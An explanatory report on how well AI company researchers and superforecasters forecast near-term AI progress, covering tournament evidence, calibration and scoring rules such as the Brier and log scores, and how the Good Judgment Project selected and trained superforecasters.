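# How well AI company researchers and superforecasters predict near-term AI progress

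## The two groups and the questions they are asked

Forecasts of AI progress estimate what AI systems will be able to do by some date, usually as probabilities. People who have to plan around AI can turn to two groups for these forecasts. Researchers at AI companies know the systems from building them. Superforecasters are generalists who have forecast accurately on other subjects, mostly geopolitics. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance occur, and likewise for other probabilities. Many forecasts of AI progress over three years or so have now come due, so it is in principle possible to check which group is better calibrated over that period.

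Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. One of the questions was in what year an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for secondary-school students. AI systems reached gold-level performance in July 2025. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters had given that outcome a probability of 2.3% and the experts 8.6%.

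The Olympiad result is a small win for the experts. A reader who began with no preference between the two forecasts should now favour the experts' by odds of about 3.7 to 1, which is 8.6 divided by 2.3. But both groups thought the event unlikely, and calibration can only be judged over many forecasts. If a forecaster gives 2.3% to a large number of unrelated events, about one in 43 of them should happen, and the Olympiad alone can't show whether this was one of those. People also remember the case because it happened sooner than expected, and surprises of that kind always favour whoever gave the higher probability. A forecaster who gave high probabilities to everything would look good here and bad on all the events that didn't happen. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found overall parity between superforecasters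 and experts across the 38 tournament questions that had settled by mid-2025, which covered AI and other subjects from nuclear weapons to climate technology.

Another difficulty is that the Institute recruited the experts in that tournament for their knowledge of a subject, not as employees of AI companies. Much of the published evidence has a similar problem, so the labels need some care.

### Who belongs to which group

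In this report, an AI company researcher is someone who does technical work at a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that develops frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day). Surveys rarely isolate these researchers and tend to use a broader industry category. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a monthly survey run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which looked for industry professionals either through their contributions to frontier models or through their employment at AI-related companies that had raised a great deal of money. This category includes engineers who train models at OpenAI, but presumably also engineers at well-funded start-ups that have never trained a large model, who are not AI company researchers in the sense used here.

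"AI expert" is a broader category still. Murphy and colleagues also recruited computer scientists who study AI, economists who study its effects, and research staff at policy organisations. Of the 280 participants in these three groups and industry, 57 came through the industry search and 96 through the policy search. Some participants are grouped differently from how they were recruited. In most of the results, a scientist whom the panel found through highly cited papers, but who has since moved to a leading AI company, counts as industry.

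The blurring may not do much harm. Murphy and colleagues found that the forecasts of their four kinds of expert differed little, and rarely by a statistically significant amount. However, that finding doesn't cover how accurate the forecasts turned out to be. An average over the whole industry category could also hide a gap between staff at the leading developers and staff elsewhere. The heads of the leading companies have publicly predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, and most of the panel rejects dates that early. A chief executive's prediction is therefore poor evidence of what the company's researchers think, though it is often the only evidence readers have.

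The word "superforecaster" had a narrow meaning at first. It comes from the Good Judgment Project, which competed in a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Murphy and colleagues still follow the original usage closely. Most superforecasters in their panel qualified by ranking in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of that tournament. The rest did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, and the company Good Judgment Inc. then added them to its list. The company treats the word as its property, and its *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* carries a notice that "Superforecaster" is a registered trademark.

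Others use "superforecaster" more loosely. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor, commissioned forecasts of AI test scores in 2021 through Hypermind, a crowd forecasting platform. Reviewing them two years later in *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, Steinhardt (2023) ranked the performance of the 2022 tournament's superforecasters above that of "Hypermind superforecasters". He defines the term in a footnote as "a generalist forecaster with a strong prior track record", but doesn't say how Hypermind's forecasters qualified. One reader who had taken part in both efforts commented on the post that Hypermind's traders seemed less informed to him. Results for one group therefore shouldn't be assumed to hold for the other just because both are called superforecasters.

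Research on AI systems that make forecasts has stretched the term in a different way. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that studies use different criteria for "superforecaster level", and that recent ones take it to mean the combined forecast of a group of forecasting experts. Combining forecasts usually makes them more accurate, so such a group may beat a lone researcher only because its forecasts were combined.

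### Yes or no, a number, or a date

In this report, a near-term question is one about AI progress whose answer becomes known within about three years of the forecast, a limit the Olympiad question only just meets.

Many of these questions rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare one AI system with another or this year's best with last year's. For example, MMLU consists of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level, and MATH consists of mathematics contest problems that require a written answer. OSWorld tests AI systems on simple computer tasks. Forecasters like benchmarks because a score leaves less room for argument than a phrase such as "human-level".

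The simplest questions have a yes-or-no answer, and the forecaster gives a single probability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of whether an AI system will score above 90% on MMLU by 2025. Many yes-or-no questions that platforms classify as AI questions have little to do with what the technology can do. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes a recent contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus in which one question was whether Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on 1 May 2026, which it was. An engineer's knowledge of model training is not much help with that question, and a generalist who follows US politics might well do better. The mix of questions can therefore bias a comparison between the two groups.

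Number questions ask for a quantity, and the forecaster spreads probability over the possible values. Steinhardt asked for the highest accuracy that any system would credibly reach on MATH by 30 June 2023. The answer was 69.6%, which fell at the 41st percentile of his own forecast, registered a year earlier, meaning he had put a 41% chance on a lower score. A spread is more informative than a single probability because a forecaster can err by setting the whole range too low or by making it too narrow. The spread can also depend on the software. The participant who commented on Steinhardt's post recalled that an earlier version of Hypermind's interface had limited how wide a spread a forecaster could enter. If so, this limit caused some of the apparent overconfidence in that year's forecasts.

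The score used to judge a forecast can be disputed or later corrected. After Steinhardt's closing date, a paper reported that a version of GPT-4 that could run code scored 84.3% on MATH. Readers of his post disagreed about whether this result should count, and some argued that contestants in such exams may not use calculators. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* first gave the best OSWorld score as 66.3% and later revised it to 72.6%. The median forecast was 60%, so the revision doubled the forecast's error from 6.3 to 12.6 percentage points.

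The third kind of question asks for a date, as the Olympiad question did. A forecaster who spreads probability over future years also gives the chance that the event will happen by the end of any one of them. Date questions stay open until the event happens, so scoring them only once they settle biases the results. If someone in 2025 collected all the date questions from 2022 that had settled, the sample would contain only events that came quickly. Forecasters who expected fast progress would look better than they deserve, because the questions on which they were wrong would still be open. The remedy is to fix a cut-off date in advance and score every question as a yes or a no at that point, so that events that haven't happened count too.

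### How close the evidence comes

No published study appears to have scored current staff of frontier AI developers against superforecasters on one large set of settled questions. Good Judgment sets out the conditions for such a test in its invitation to the leading AI companies to a different kind of contest, about AI forecasting: the same questions, start time, information and scoring rules for everyone, and enough questions to matter. The existing comparisons meet these conditions only in part.

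The largest count of settled questions comes from a tournament that involved neither group as such. In 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts of AI progress from Metaculus, where members of the public can take part. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found that 69 of its 111 questions had settled unambiguously by June 2023. Their horizons ran from six months to more than six years, so not all of them were near-term. The other main bodies of evidence come nearer on one side or the other:

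| Evidence | Who represents AI knowledge | Who represents forecasting skill | Settled questions about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament (Forecasting Research Institute) | Subject experts | Superforecasters with proven records | Four test results and some other indicators, among 38 questions on all subjects |
| Commissioned forecasts (Steinhardt) | Steinhardt himself | Forecasters on Hypermind | Two scores for June 2023 |
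| Expert panel (Murphy and colleagues) | Industry experts, academics, policy staff | Superforecasters from Good Judgment's list | Accuracy comparison left for later in the 2025 paper |
| Metaculus tournament (Prieto) | The Metaculus crowd | The same crowd | 69 by June 2023 |
| Survey of 2025 forecasts (Epoch AI) | Survey respondents | The same respondents | At least five test scores |
| Public predictions by company staff | Company leaders and researchers | Nobody, as a rule | Varies, often with loose wording |

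The 2022 tournament is the best source on the forecasting side because superforecasters and experts answered the same questions. However, its results are about AI experts in general rather than AI company researchers, and only a handful of its settled questions concern AI. Steinhardt's exercise is smaller, and he warns that his own record rests on two outcomes. Company predictions come from the researchers this report is about, but there are usually no forecasts from anyone else to compare them with.

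The panel could eventually come closest to measuring how well the two groups predict near-term AI progress. Murphy and colleagues write the rules for settling each question before anyone answers, tie part of the payment to accuracy, and include questions that settle as early as the end of 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the fourth wave asked about AI research and development and about hiring at technology companies, subjects on which company staff ought to have an advantage. But only 57 panelists came from the industry search, so researchers at the leading developers are probably a small subgroup, and a few unusually good or bad forecasters could move its average.

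Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with separate calibration records for machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. They recommend this because of longer-range forecasts, especially of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. They define AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. They found "no empirical basis" for weighting AI researchers' knowledge of the field against superforecasters' skill at prediction in forecasting AGI.

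RAND says that language models drafted most of the report and that people then checked and revised it, but the checkers missed some problems on this topic. According to the report, machine-learning researchers' calibration improved between the first and second years of Steinhardt's exercise, but Steinhardt describes no such measurement. His low opinion of experts in the first year came from informal hallway conversations, while the second-year forecasts were formal and carried a small reward for accuracy. He offers this change in effort as one likely explanation for the difference. The report also describes Hypermind's forecasters as underestimating progress by the widest margins. That is true for MMLU, but the MATH result fell within their range, and Steinhardt thought they had done better on MATH than he had.

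The recommendation holds despite these slips, because it rests on the absence of data. The second step, using near-term records to decide how much weight to give distant forecasts, is less secure. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the settled questions with their estimates of various catastrophic risks by 2100 and found correlations close to zero. The accurate forecasters had no shared view of the long run for others to defer to.

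## How calibration and resolution are measured

To measure calibration, an analyst needs to know what probability the forecaster gave on each question and whether the event happened. The analyst can use the same records to measure resolution, which is how far the forecaster's probabilities separate the events that happen from the events that don't. Forecasters can do well on one and badly on the other, so AI company researchers could be better calibrated than superforecasters but have worse resolution, or the reverse.

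### Drawing a calibration curve

The analyst groups forecasts with similar probabilities, for example those below 20%, those from 20% to 40%, and so on. For each group, they average the stated probabilities and calculate the share of events that happened. The calibration curve plots this share against the average probability. If the forecaster is well calibrated, the points lie close to the diagonal, where the two numbers are equal.

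*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), an early example from the US Weather Bureau, sorted 85 forecasts of rain into five groups by stated probability. From the lowest group (below 20%) to the highest (80% or more), it rained 7%, 10%, 29%, 40% and 50% of the time. Plotted against the midpoints of the groups, all five rates fall below the diagonal, so the forecaster overestimated the chance of rain. It still rained more often in the groups with higher forecasts, and Brier concluded that the forecaster should adjust his scale.

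An overconfident forecaster's curve is flatter than the diagonal, because events they give 10% happen more often than that and events they give 90% happen less often. Underconfidence makes the curve steeper. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes language models as underconfident in this way, for example giving 60% to an event whose true probability is 85%. If the whole curve lies above the diagonal, the forecaster's probabilities were too low at every level. When all the questions are about whether AI will reach some milestone by a given date, this means the forecaster expected slower progress than occurred.

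Luck also affects measured calibration. For n independent forecasts at probability p, the standard error of the share of events that happen is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. Ten forecasts at 80% give a standard error of about 13 percentage points. A perfectly calibrated forecaster has a 12% chance of seeing six or fewer of those ten events happen, which would look like clear overconfidence. Reducing the standard error to five percentage points takes 64 forecasts at 80%, and more if the questions are correlated.

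Studies of AI forecasts rarely have enough settled questions to measure calibration precisely. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament has 38. Dividing them evenly into five groups leaves about eight per group, which gives a standard error of 14 percentage points for forecasts of 80%. Too few of the 38 are about AI to plot a separate calibration curve for them.

The choice of groups also affects the calibration curve. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested three language models on 568 settled questions from Metaculus. The curve for Claude, one of the models, spikes between 50% and 60%, where every event happened, but that group contained only three questions. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, divided the same 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, into nine, ten and eleven groups and got three very different curves.

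To fix this, Dimitriadis and colleagues use the data to choose the groups, assuming that the true curve never slopes downwards. If a group of higher forecasts came true less often than the group just below it, they merge the two, and they repeat this until no such pair is left. They also draw a band around the diagonal to show how far luck alone would usually move a calibrated forecaster's curve. Most AI studies have so few questions that the band is probably more useful than the grouping method, because it would often be wide enough to contain the curves of both the researchers and the superforecasters.

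### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score summarises a forecaster's record as the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. Brier's original formula added the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so his scores ran from 0 to 2 and are twice as large as the ones in this report. Brier scores from two publications are directly comparable only if both use the same scale.

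Brier wanted a score that forecasters couldn't improve by saying something other than what they believed. Suppose someone believes an event has a 70% chance. If they say 70%, their expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. Saying 90% raises it to 0.25, and saying 100% to 0.30. Statisticians call a score like this strictly proper, because forecasters minimize their expected penalty only by saying what they believe. Counting how often a forecaster was on the right side of 50% isn't strictly proper, because someone who believes 60% loses nothing by saying 99%.

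In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the Brier score splits into three parts:

score = calibration error − resolution + outcome uncertainty

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, gives the formulas, which start from the same groups as a calibration curve:

- Calibration error: for each group, square the gap between the stated probability and the share of events that happened. Average these squares, weighting each group by its number of forecasts. (Meteorologists call this part "reliability", although a high value is bad.)
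- Resolution: for each group, square the gap between the share that happened in the group and the share that happened overall, and average in the same way.
- Outcome uncertainty: multiply the overall share that happened by the share that didn't. This part depends only on the questions, so it is the same for everyone who answers them.

Suppose two forecasters answer the same 100 questions about AI milestones, and 40 of the events happen. Forecaster A gives a 40% probability every time. Forecaster B gives 10% on 50 questions, and 10 of those events happen. On the other 50, B gives 80%, and 30 happen.

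| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.025 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.040 |
| Outcome uncertainty | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| Brier score | 0.240 | 0.225 |

A is perfectly calibrated, since 40% of the events happened. The events B gave a 10% chance happened 20% of the time, and those B gave 80% happened 60% of the time, so B's calibration error is ½ × 0.1² + ½ × 0.2², or 0.025. But the events B thought likely happened three times as often as those B thought unlikely. Both groups' rates are 20 percentage points from the overall rate of 40%, so B's resolution is 0.2², or 0.04. This exceeds the calibration error, so B gets the better score despite being worse calibrated. B's forecasts are also more useful for deciding which AI milestones to prepare for, since A's give no reason to prepare for one rather than another.

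Siegert shows another way to interpret calibration error and resolution. Replacing each of B's probabilities with the share of those events that happened changes 10% to 20% and 80% to 60%. The score falls from 0.225 to 0.200, and this improvement of 0.025 is the calibration error. The difference between 0.200 and A's score of 0.240 is B's resolution. An outsider can therefore remove calibration error from a forecaster's record by relabelling the probabilities, at least if the forecaster keeps making the same mistakes. Relabelling could not give A any resolution, because A gave every question the same probability. If company researchers turned out to be like B, a reader could correct their probabilities and benefit from their knowledge.

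But a hundred questions are not enough to be sure that B is the better forecaster. If we treat them as a random sample, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is about 0.03, twice the difference. The evidence that B is poorly calibrated is much stronger. If the fifty events to which B gave an 80% chance had really been 80% likely, the chance of 30 or fewer happening would have been about one in a thousand. It can therefore be easier to show that a forecaster is miscalibrated than to show which of two forecasters is more accurate.

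With fewer questions, measurements of calibration error and resolution become less reliable. Calibration error squares the gap between each forecast probability and the share of those events that happened, so chance deviations in opposite directions don't cancel out. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes ten forecasts at 80% can expect a calibration error of 0.016 in that group from chance alone. Chance also inflates resolution, because the shares vary between small groups even if the forecaster can't tell which events are more likely.

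*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) calls a forecast useful if its resolution is larger than its calibration error, as B's is. Such a forecast scores better than A, who gives the overall frequency every time. Beating A is harder than it looks because nobody knows the overall frequency in advance. In the example, a forecaster who expected slow progress and said 20% on every question would have scored 0.28.

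The baseline can also be too easy to beat. Siegert calculated the same three parts for forecasts of average summer temperatures in Europe, using a score for numerical forecasts in place of the Brier score. Compared with a baseline that used only the historical distribution of temperatures, the forecasts had a resolution of 0.079 degrees. Compared with a better baseline that took account of the previous year's temperature, their resolution was only 0.043 degrees. AI benchmark scores also tend to rise from year to year, so the fair baseline for forecasts of AI progress is a simple extension of the recent trend.

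*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) warns that scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare, because some questions are easier than others. In Spiro's study, for example, the Metaculus community had a Brier score of 0.084 on all 568 questions. Spiro then removed the questions that all three language models had answered correctly and with near certainty, since the models might have seen those answers in training. The community's score on the remaining 414 was 0.100, even though its forecasts were the same, because those questions were harder. So a company researcher's score on questions about model training and a superforecaster's score on questions about elections can't show which of them forecasts better.

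Two forecasters can also have similar scores for different reasons. In Spiro's test, GPT-4o and Gemini had Brier scores of 0.183 and 0.182. Their calibration error, measured as the average unsquared gap between stated probability and observed frequency, was 11.5 percentage points for GPT-4o and 14.9 for Gemini. Gemini was worse calibrated, so it presumably had better resolution.

### The log score

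The log score is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. It is always zero or negative, and higher is better. With natural logarithms, a forecaster who said 80% scores −0.22 if the event happens and −1.61 if it doesn't. Some publications reverse the sign so that lower is better. Like the Brier score, the log score is strictly proper. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), Metaculus uses the log score and Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, so the two sites' scores are on different scales.

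The log and Brier scores differ mainly in how heavily they penalize small probabilities on events that happen. Halving the probability always adds 0.69 to the log penalty, whether the forecast drops from 80% to 40% or from 2% to 1%. The Brier penalty for one question can't exceed 1, and it is already 0.96 for a forecast of 2%, so dropping to 1% adds only 0.02.

The Olympiad forecasts from the 2022 tournament show how this works, if one treats each group's figure as a single forecast. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would win gold in time, and the experts gave 8.6%. One did, so the superforecasters get a Brier penalty of 0.95 and the experts 0.84, which makes the two forecasts look similarly bad. The log scores are −3.77 and −2.45. The difference of 1.32 is the logarithm of 3.7, the ratio of the experts' probability to the superforecasters'. If no AI system had won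 gold in time, the superforecasters would have had the better log score, but only by 0.07. Over many questions like this one, the lower forecast gets the better total log score only if fewer than about one in twenty of the events happen.

A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets a log score of minus infinity, and their average stays there however well they forecast later. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) reports that the organisers of a US influenza forecasting contest therefore cut scores off at −10. This made the score improper, because a forecaster whose probability is already low enough to score −10 loses nothing by replacing it with zero.

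The choice of score can change how forecasters rank. Among 26 models in the influenza contest, Bracher and colleagues found two whose central forecasts were quite accurate but which gave too little probability to extreme outcomes. These two did comparatively well on scores based on distance from the outcome but exceptionally badly on the log score. They think the log score may suit cases where a single badly misguided forecast is very harmful. It therefore arguably suits a government that mainly fears missing a sudden jump in AI capabilities better than a company planning next year's budget.

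### Scoring forecasts of a number

When a question asks for a number, forecasters usually answer with a few percentiles. The 10th and 90th percentiles form an 80% interval, meaning the forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that the outcome will fall between them.

The simplest check on calibration is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the intervals. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (Bosse, Gruson and colleagues, 2022) explains that 50% intervals should contain about half of the outcomes and 90% intervals about nine in ten. Lower coverage means the intervals were too narrow or in the wrong place, and higher coverage means they were too wide. Two of the influenza models had 80% intervals that contained 88% and 100% of the outcomes, so their intervals were too wide. Coverage has the same sampling error as a calibration curve. The standard error is 13 points for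 ten 80% intervals, the same as for ten forecasts of 80%.

Coverage treats every miss the same, regardless of how far outside the interval the outcome fell or on which side. The percentile of the forecast at which the outcome fell, called the probability integral transform, gives more information. For Steinhardt's forecast of the MATH benchmark, this was the 41st percentile. Over many questions, a calibrated forecaster's outcomes are spread evenly, with about a tenth below the 10th percentile, a tenth between the 10th and the 20th, and so on. Outcomes pile up at both ends if the intervals are too narrow, bunch in the middle if they are too wide, and bunch towards the top if the forecasts are too low.

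Bosse and colleagues caution that an even spread doesn't prove good calibration. If someone's forecasts are too low for coding benchmarks and too high for robotics, outcomes could bunch at the top for coding and at the bottom for robotics, and the two patterns could cancel out when combined. They also advise against formal tests for evenness in most cases, because forecasts are often correlated.

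Neither coverage nor percentiles measure how precise a forecast is. A forecaster who gives the same very broad range for every benchmark can be well calibrated and almost useless, like forecaster A. The pinball loss measures both precision and calibration, and scores each percentile separately. If the outcome is above the stated value, the loss is the distance between them multiplied by the percentile's level (0.9 for the 90th percentile). If the outcome is below, the loss is the distance multiplied by one minus the level (0.1 for the 90th). At the 90th percentile, a point of error therefore adds nine times as much to the loss when the outcome is above the stated value as when it is below. Forecasters minimise their expected loss at this percentile by giving the value they think has a 10% chance of being exceeded.

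The table below uses invented percentiles for the OSWorld question, whose first outcome was 66.3% and whose revised outcome was 72.6%. The last two columns give the average pinball loss over the three percentiles, in percentage points.

| Forecast | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Loss if outcome is 66.3% | Loss if outcome is 72.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 50% | 60% | 70% | 1.72 | 3.63 |
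| Wide | 40% | 60% | 80% | 2.38 | 3.43 |
| Higher | 60% | 70% | 80% | 1.28 | 1.10 |

For the narrow forecast and the revised outcome, the three losses are 0.1 × 22.6 for the 10th percentile, 0.5 × 12.6 for the median and 0.9 × 2.6 for the 90th, which average 3.63. With the first outcome, the narrow forecast has a lower average loss than the wide one, because 66.3% falls inside both intervals and the narrow one is more precise. With the revised outcome, the wide forecast's loss is slightly lower. The higher forecast, which has the same width as the narrow one, has the lowest loss with both outcomes.

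If a forecaster gives a complete distribution and not just three percentiles, the usual measure is the continuous ranked probability score. A forecast of a benchmark result implies a probability that the result will be at most 50%, another that it will be at most 51%, and so on for every possible threshold. Gneiting and Raftery explain the score as the sum of the Brier scores for all of these yes-or-no forecasts. The score is in the same units as the quantity being forecast, and for someone who names a single number with certainty, it is the distance between that number and the outcome. Averaging the pinball loss over many evenly spaced percentiles and doubling the average gives nearly the same answer.

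These scores give a forecast partial credit for being close to the outcome, but the log score doesn't. Bracher and colleagues illustrate this with two forecasts of a count, a broad one centred on 60 and a narrower one centred on 80, when the outcome is 190. The broad forecast gets a slightly better log score because it puts a little more probability on 190. The narrower forecast does better on a weighted average of interval scores, which approximates the continuous ranked probability score, because most of it is closer to 190. Bracher and colleagues suggest that if the count were hospital beds, the narrower forecast would have led to better preparation. A drawback of these scores is that they are in the units of the quantity being forecast, so large quantities dominate the average. An error of 10 billion dollars in a forecast of AI company revenue would outweigh every error on a benchmark,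 so an analyst has to rescale such questions or report them separately.

### Too slow or too narrow

A forecaster can be miscalibrated because they always underestimate the pace of progress, which is a directional error, or because their intervals are too narrow. Both errors reduce coverage. In the OSWorld example, 72.6% falls outside the narrow forecast's 80% interval, but one miss isn't enough to tell which error caused it. Over many questions, intervals that are too narrow but roughly in the right place miss in both directions, while a forecaster who always underestimates progress keeps missing in the same direction.

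The distinction matters because the corrections differ. Widening the intervals of someone who always underestimates progress restores their coverage, but the median stays too low and the forecast becomes less precise. In the table, widening the interval cut the loss from 3.63 to 3.43, and moving the whole forecast up by ten points cut it to 1.10. Forecasts of physical quantities often need both corrections. Before analysing the temperature forecasts, Siegert subtracted 0.64 degrees from each because they were too warm on average. He then corrected the remaining errors, including those in the spread, and the score improved only slightly, from 0.138 to 0.136 degrees.

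For yes-or-no questions, the two corrections can give the same result for low probabilities but different results for high ones. Suppose that events a forecaster gives 10% happen 25% of the time. If the forecaster is overconfident, their high probabilities are too high, and taking the square root of the odds corrects both errors. Odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 3, so 10% becomes 25%, and 90% becomes 75%. If the forecaster instead expects progress to be too slow, the right correction is to multiply the odds by three. This also turns 10% into 25%, but it raises 90% to about 96%. We can't tell from the low forecasts alone which correction is right. For the underconfident language models, Alur and colleagues needed the reverse of the first correction, and used a standard statistical method to push the models' probabilities away from 50%.

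The simplest measure of directional error is the average forecast minus the share of events that happened. Spiro reports this separately from the Brier score, and all three language models overestimated the probability of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points. Forecaster B had a directional error of 5 points, because B's average forecast was 45% and 40% of the events happened. B's main problem was overconfidence, since B's low forecasts were too low and the high ones were too high.

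The wording of questions can hide a directional error. A forecaster who expects slow progress might give 20% to "Will any system score above 90%?" on one benchmark and 80% to "Will the best score stay below 90%?" on another. Across many such pairs, if half of the events of each kind happen, the 20% and 80% forecasts both come true 50% of the time. The calibration curve is flat, which looks like overconfidence, and the average forecast exactly matches the share of events that happened. Analysts should therefore recode the questions so that "yes" always means faster progress before testing whether forecasts tend to be too slow or too fast.

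Even then, a correction may not hold outside the period it comes from. If all the settled questions date from a few years when AI advanced unexpectedly quickly, most forecasters will seem to have underestimated progress, and raising all their forecasts will seem to be the remedy. But forecasters whose intervals were well placed but too narrow would also miss on one side if the same surprise affected every question. Raising their forecasts would make them too high as soon as progress returned to the pace they had expected.

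## How superforecasters and AI experts are chosen and trained

Studies select superforecasters for their past forecasting scores, and usually select AI experts for their jobs or publications. If a study finds one group better calibrated than the other, the difference may come from how it selected them rather than from what they know about AI.

### The Good Judgment Project's procedure

The Good Judgment Project was one of five university-based teams in the IARPA tournament. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes its first two years. The project recruited through professional societies, research centres, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth. Anyone with a bachelor's degree could join after completing about two hours of psychological and political tests. The first year began with 2,246 participants.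 Most of the recruits were American men, and almost two thirds had some postgraduate training. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) adds that they were above average in intelligence and political knowledge, so even the ordinary forecasters in this tournament were not representative of the public.

Over the two years, participants forecast 199 events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. They chose which questions to answer and could change their forecasts until a question closed, after 102 days on average. The project paid participants a flat fee and rewarded accuracy only with a place on a leaderboard.

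The project randomly assigned its participants to 12 conditions, which differed in training and in whether people worked alone, in teams or in a prediction market. After the first year it took the five most accurate people from each condition, 60 in all, and called them superforecasters. Mellers and colleagues describe them as the top 2%. Because the project took five people from every condition, some of the 60 may have scored worse than people who just missed out in a stronger condition. The project put the superforecasters into five teams of 12 for the second year.

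The table gives average Brier scores from that second year, halved to match the scale used in this report. The columns show when people made the forecasts during the time a question was open.

| Condition | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Alone, trained | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| Regular team, no training | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
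| Regular team, trained | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

In the middle two weeks, people who had only the training scored 8% lower (better) than people with neither training nor a team. Those who had only a team scored 18% lower, and those with both scored 28% lower. Superforecasters scored 32% lower than the trained teams, and by the last week this gap had grown to 56%. These averages partly reflect which questions people chose, but the superforecasters still led by a wide margin after Mellers and colleagues adjusted for question difficulty.

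Some of the superforecasters' lead came from effort. They made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in regular teams. Mellers and colleagues found that the benefits of training and teamwork remained after adjusting for how early and how often people forecast, but they don't describe a similar check for the superforecasters.

The superforecasters had better calibration and resolution than trained members of regular teams, and Mellers and colleagues attribute their accuracy largely to resolution. Their calibration was good, but they were still overconfident, as were forecasters in every other condition shown. Across the project, forecasts of 100% did worst. Those made early in a question's forecasting period were right only about 70% of the time, mainly because people failed to update them.

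*Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives rougher estimates for the whole project. The researchers credit recruitment, training, and teams or markets with gains of about 10% each, and their statistical method of combining forecasts with another 35%. Each gain is measured against a different baseline, so they can't be meaningfully added together.

### Found or made

Mellers and colleagues found that the project's superforecasters did at least as well in the second year as in the first, with no sign of regression to the mean. This is the tendency of people who come top in a contest to fall back towards the average in later ones, because their success was partly luck. Before the second year, the project had informally asked experts what to expect of the superforecasters, and some predicted that this would happen.

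Individual results were less stable. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) cites Tetlock's book *Superforecasting* as reporting that about 70% of superforecasters kept that status from one year to the next, and that the correlation between all forecasters' accuracy in successive years was 0.65. At that correlation, a top forecaster should on average keep about 65% of their lead over the mean the next year. If scores follow a normal distribution, only about a quarter of the top 2% would finish in the top 2% again.

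The superforecasters did much better than that. Unless the project made the title easier to keep than to win, something must have offset the regression to the mean. The obvious explanation is how the project treated them in between. It gave them able teammates and a flattering title, and they worked much harder than everyone else. Tetlock and colleagues say they don't know how well the superforecasters would have done without the label. The project could have tested this by leaving a random half of the top 60 where they were. Mellers, Stone and colleagues conclude in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015) that superforecasters are partly discovered and partly created.

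This matters for AI forecasts because most of the superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel earned the title between 2011 and 2015. They still have whatever ability the project identified, but they may no longer work with their teammates or revise each forecast eight times. The 2% cutoff is also arbitrary. The blogger Scott Alexander, quoted in *Are “superforecasters” a real phenomenon?*, points out that there is no evidence of a natural break between the top 2% and everyone else.

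### What the training taught

In the first year, the project tried two training modules of about 45 minutes each. Scenario training taught people to imagine more possible futures, question their assumptions and avoid predicting too much change. Probability training taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, to average estimates from models, polls and expert panels, and to extend trends in quantities that change continuously. It also warned them about overconfidence. Both modules improved accuracy, but probability training helped more. The project later merged them into a course called CHAMPS KNOW, which also covered political knowledge.

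Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, studied the training over all four years of the tournament. It took less than an hour, and trained forecasters had Brier scores 6% to 11% better than untrained ones. An improvement of that size would lower a score of 0.20 to between 0.18 and 0.19. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than the comparison between superforecasters and everyone else. Chang and colleagues speculate that more intensive training would probably help more.

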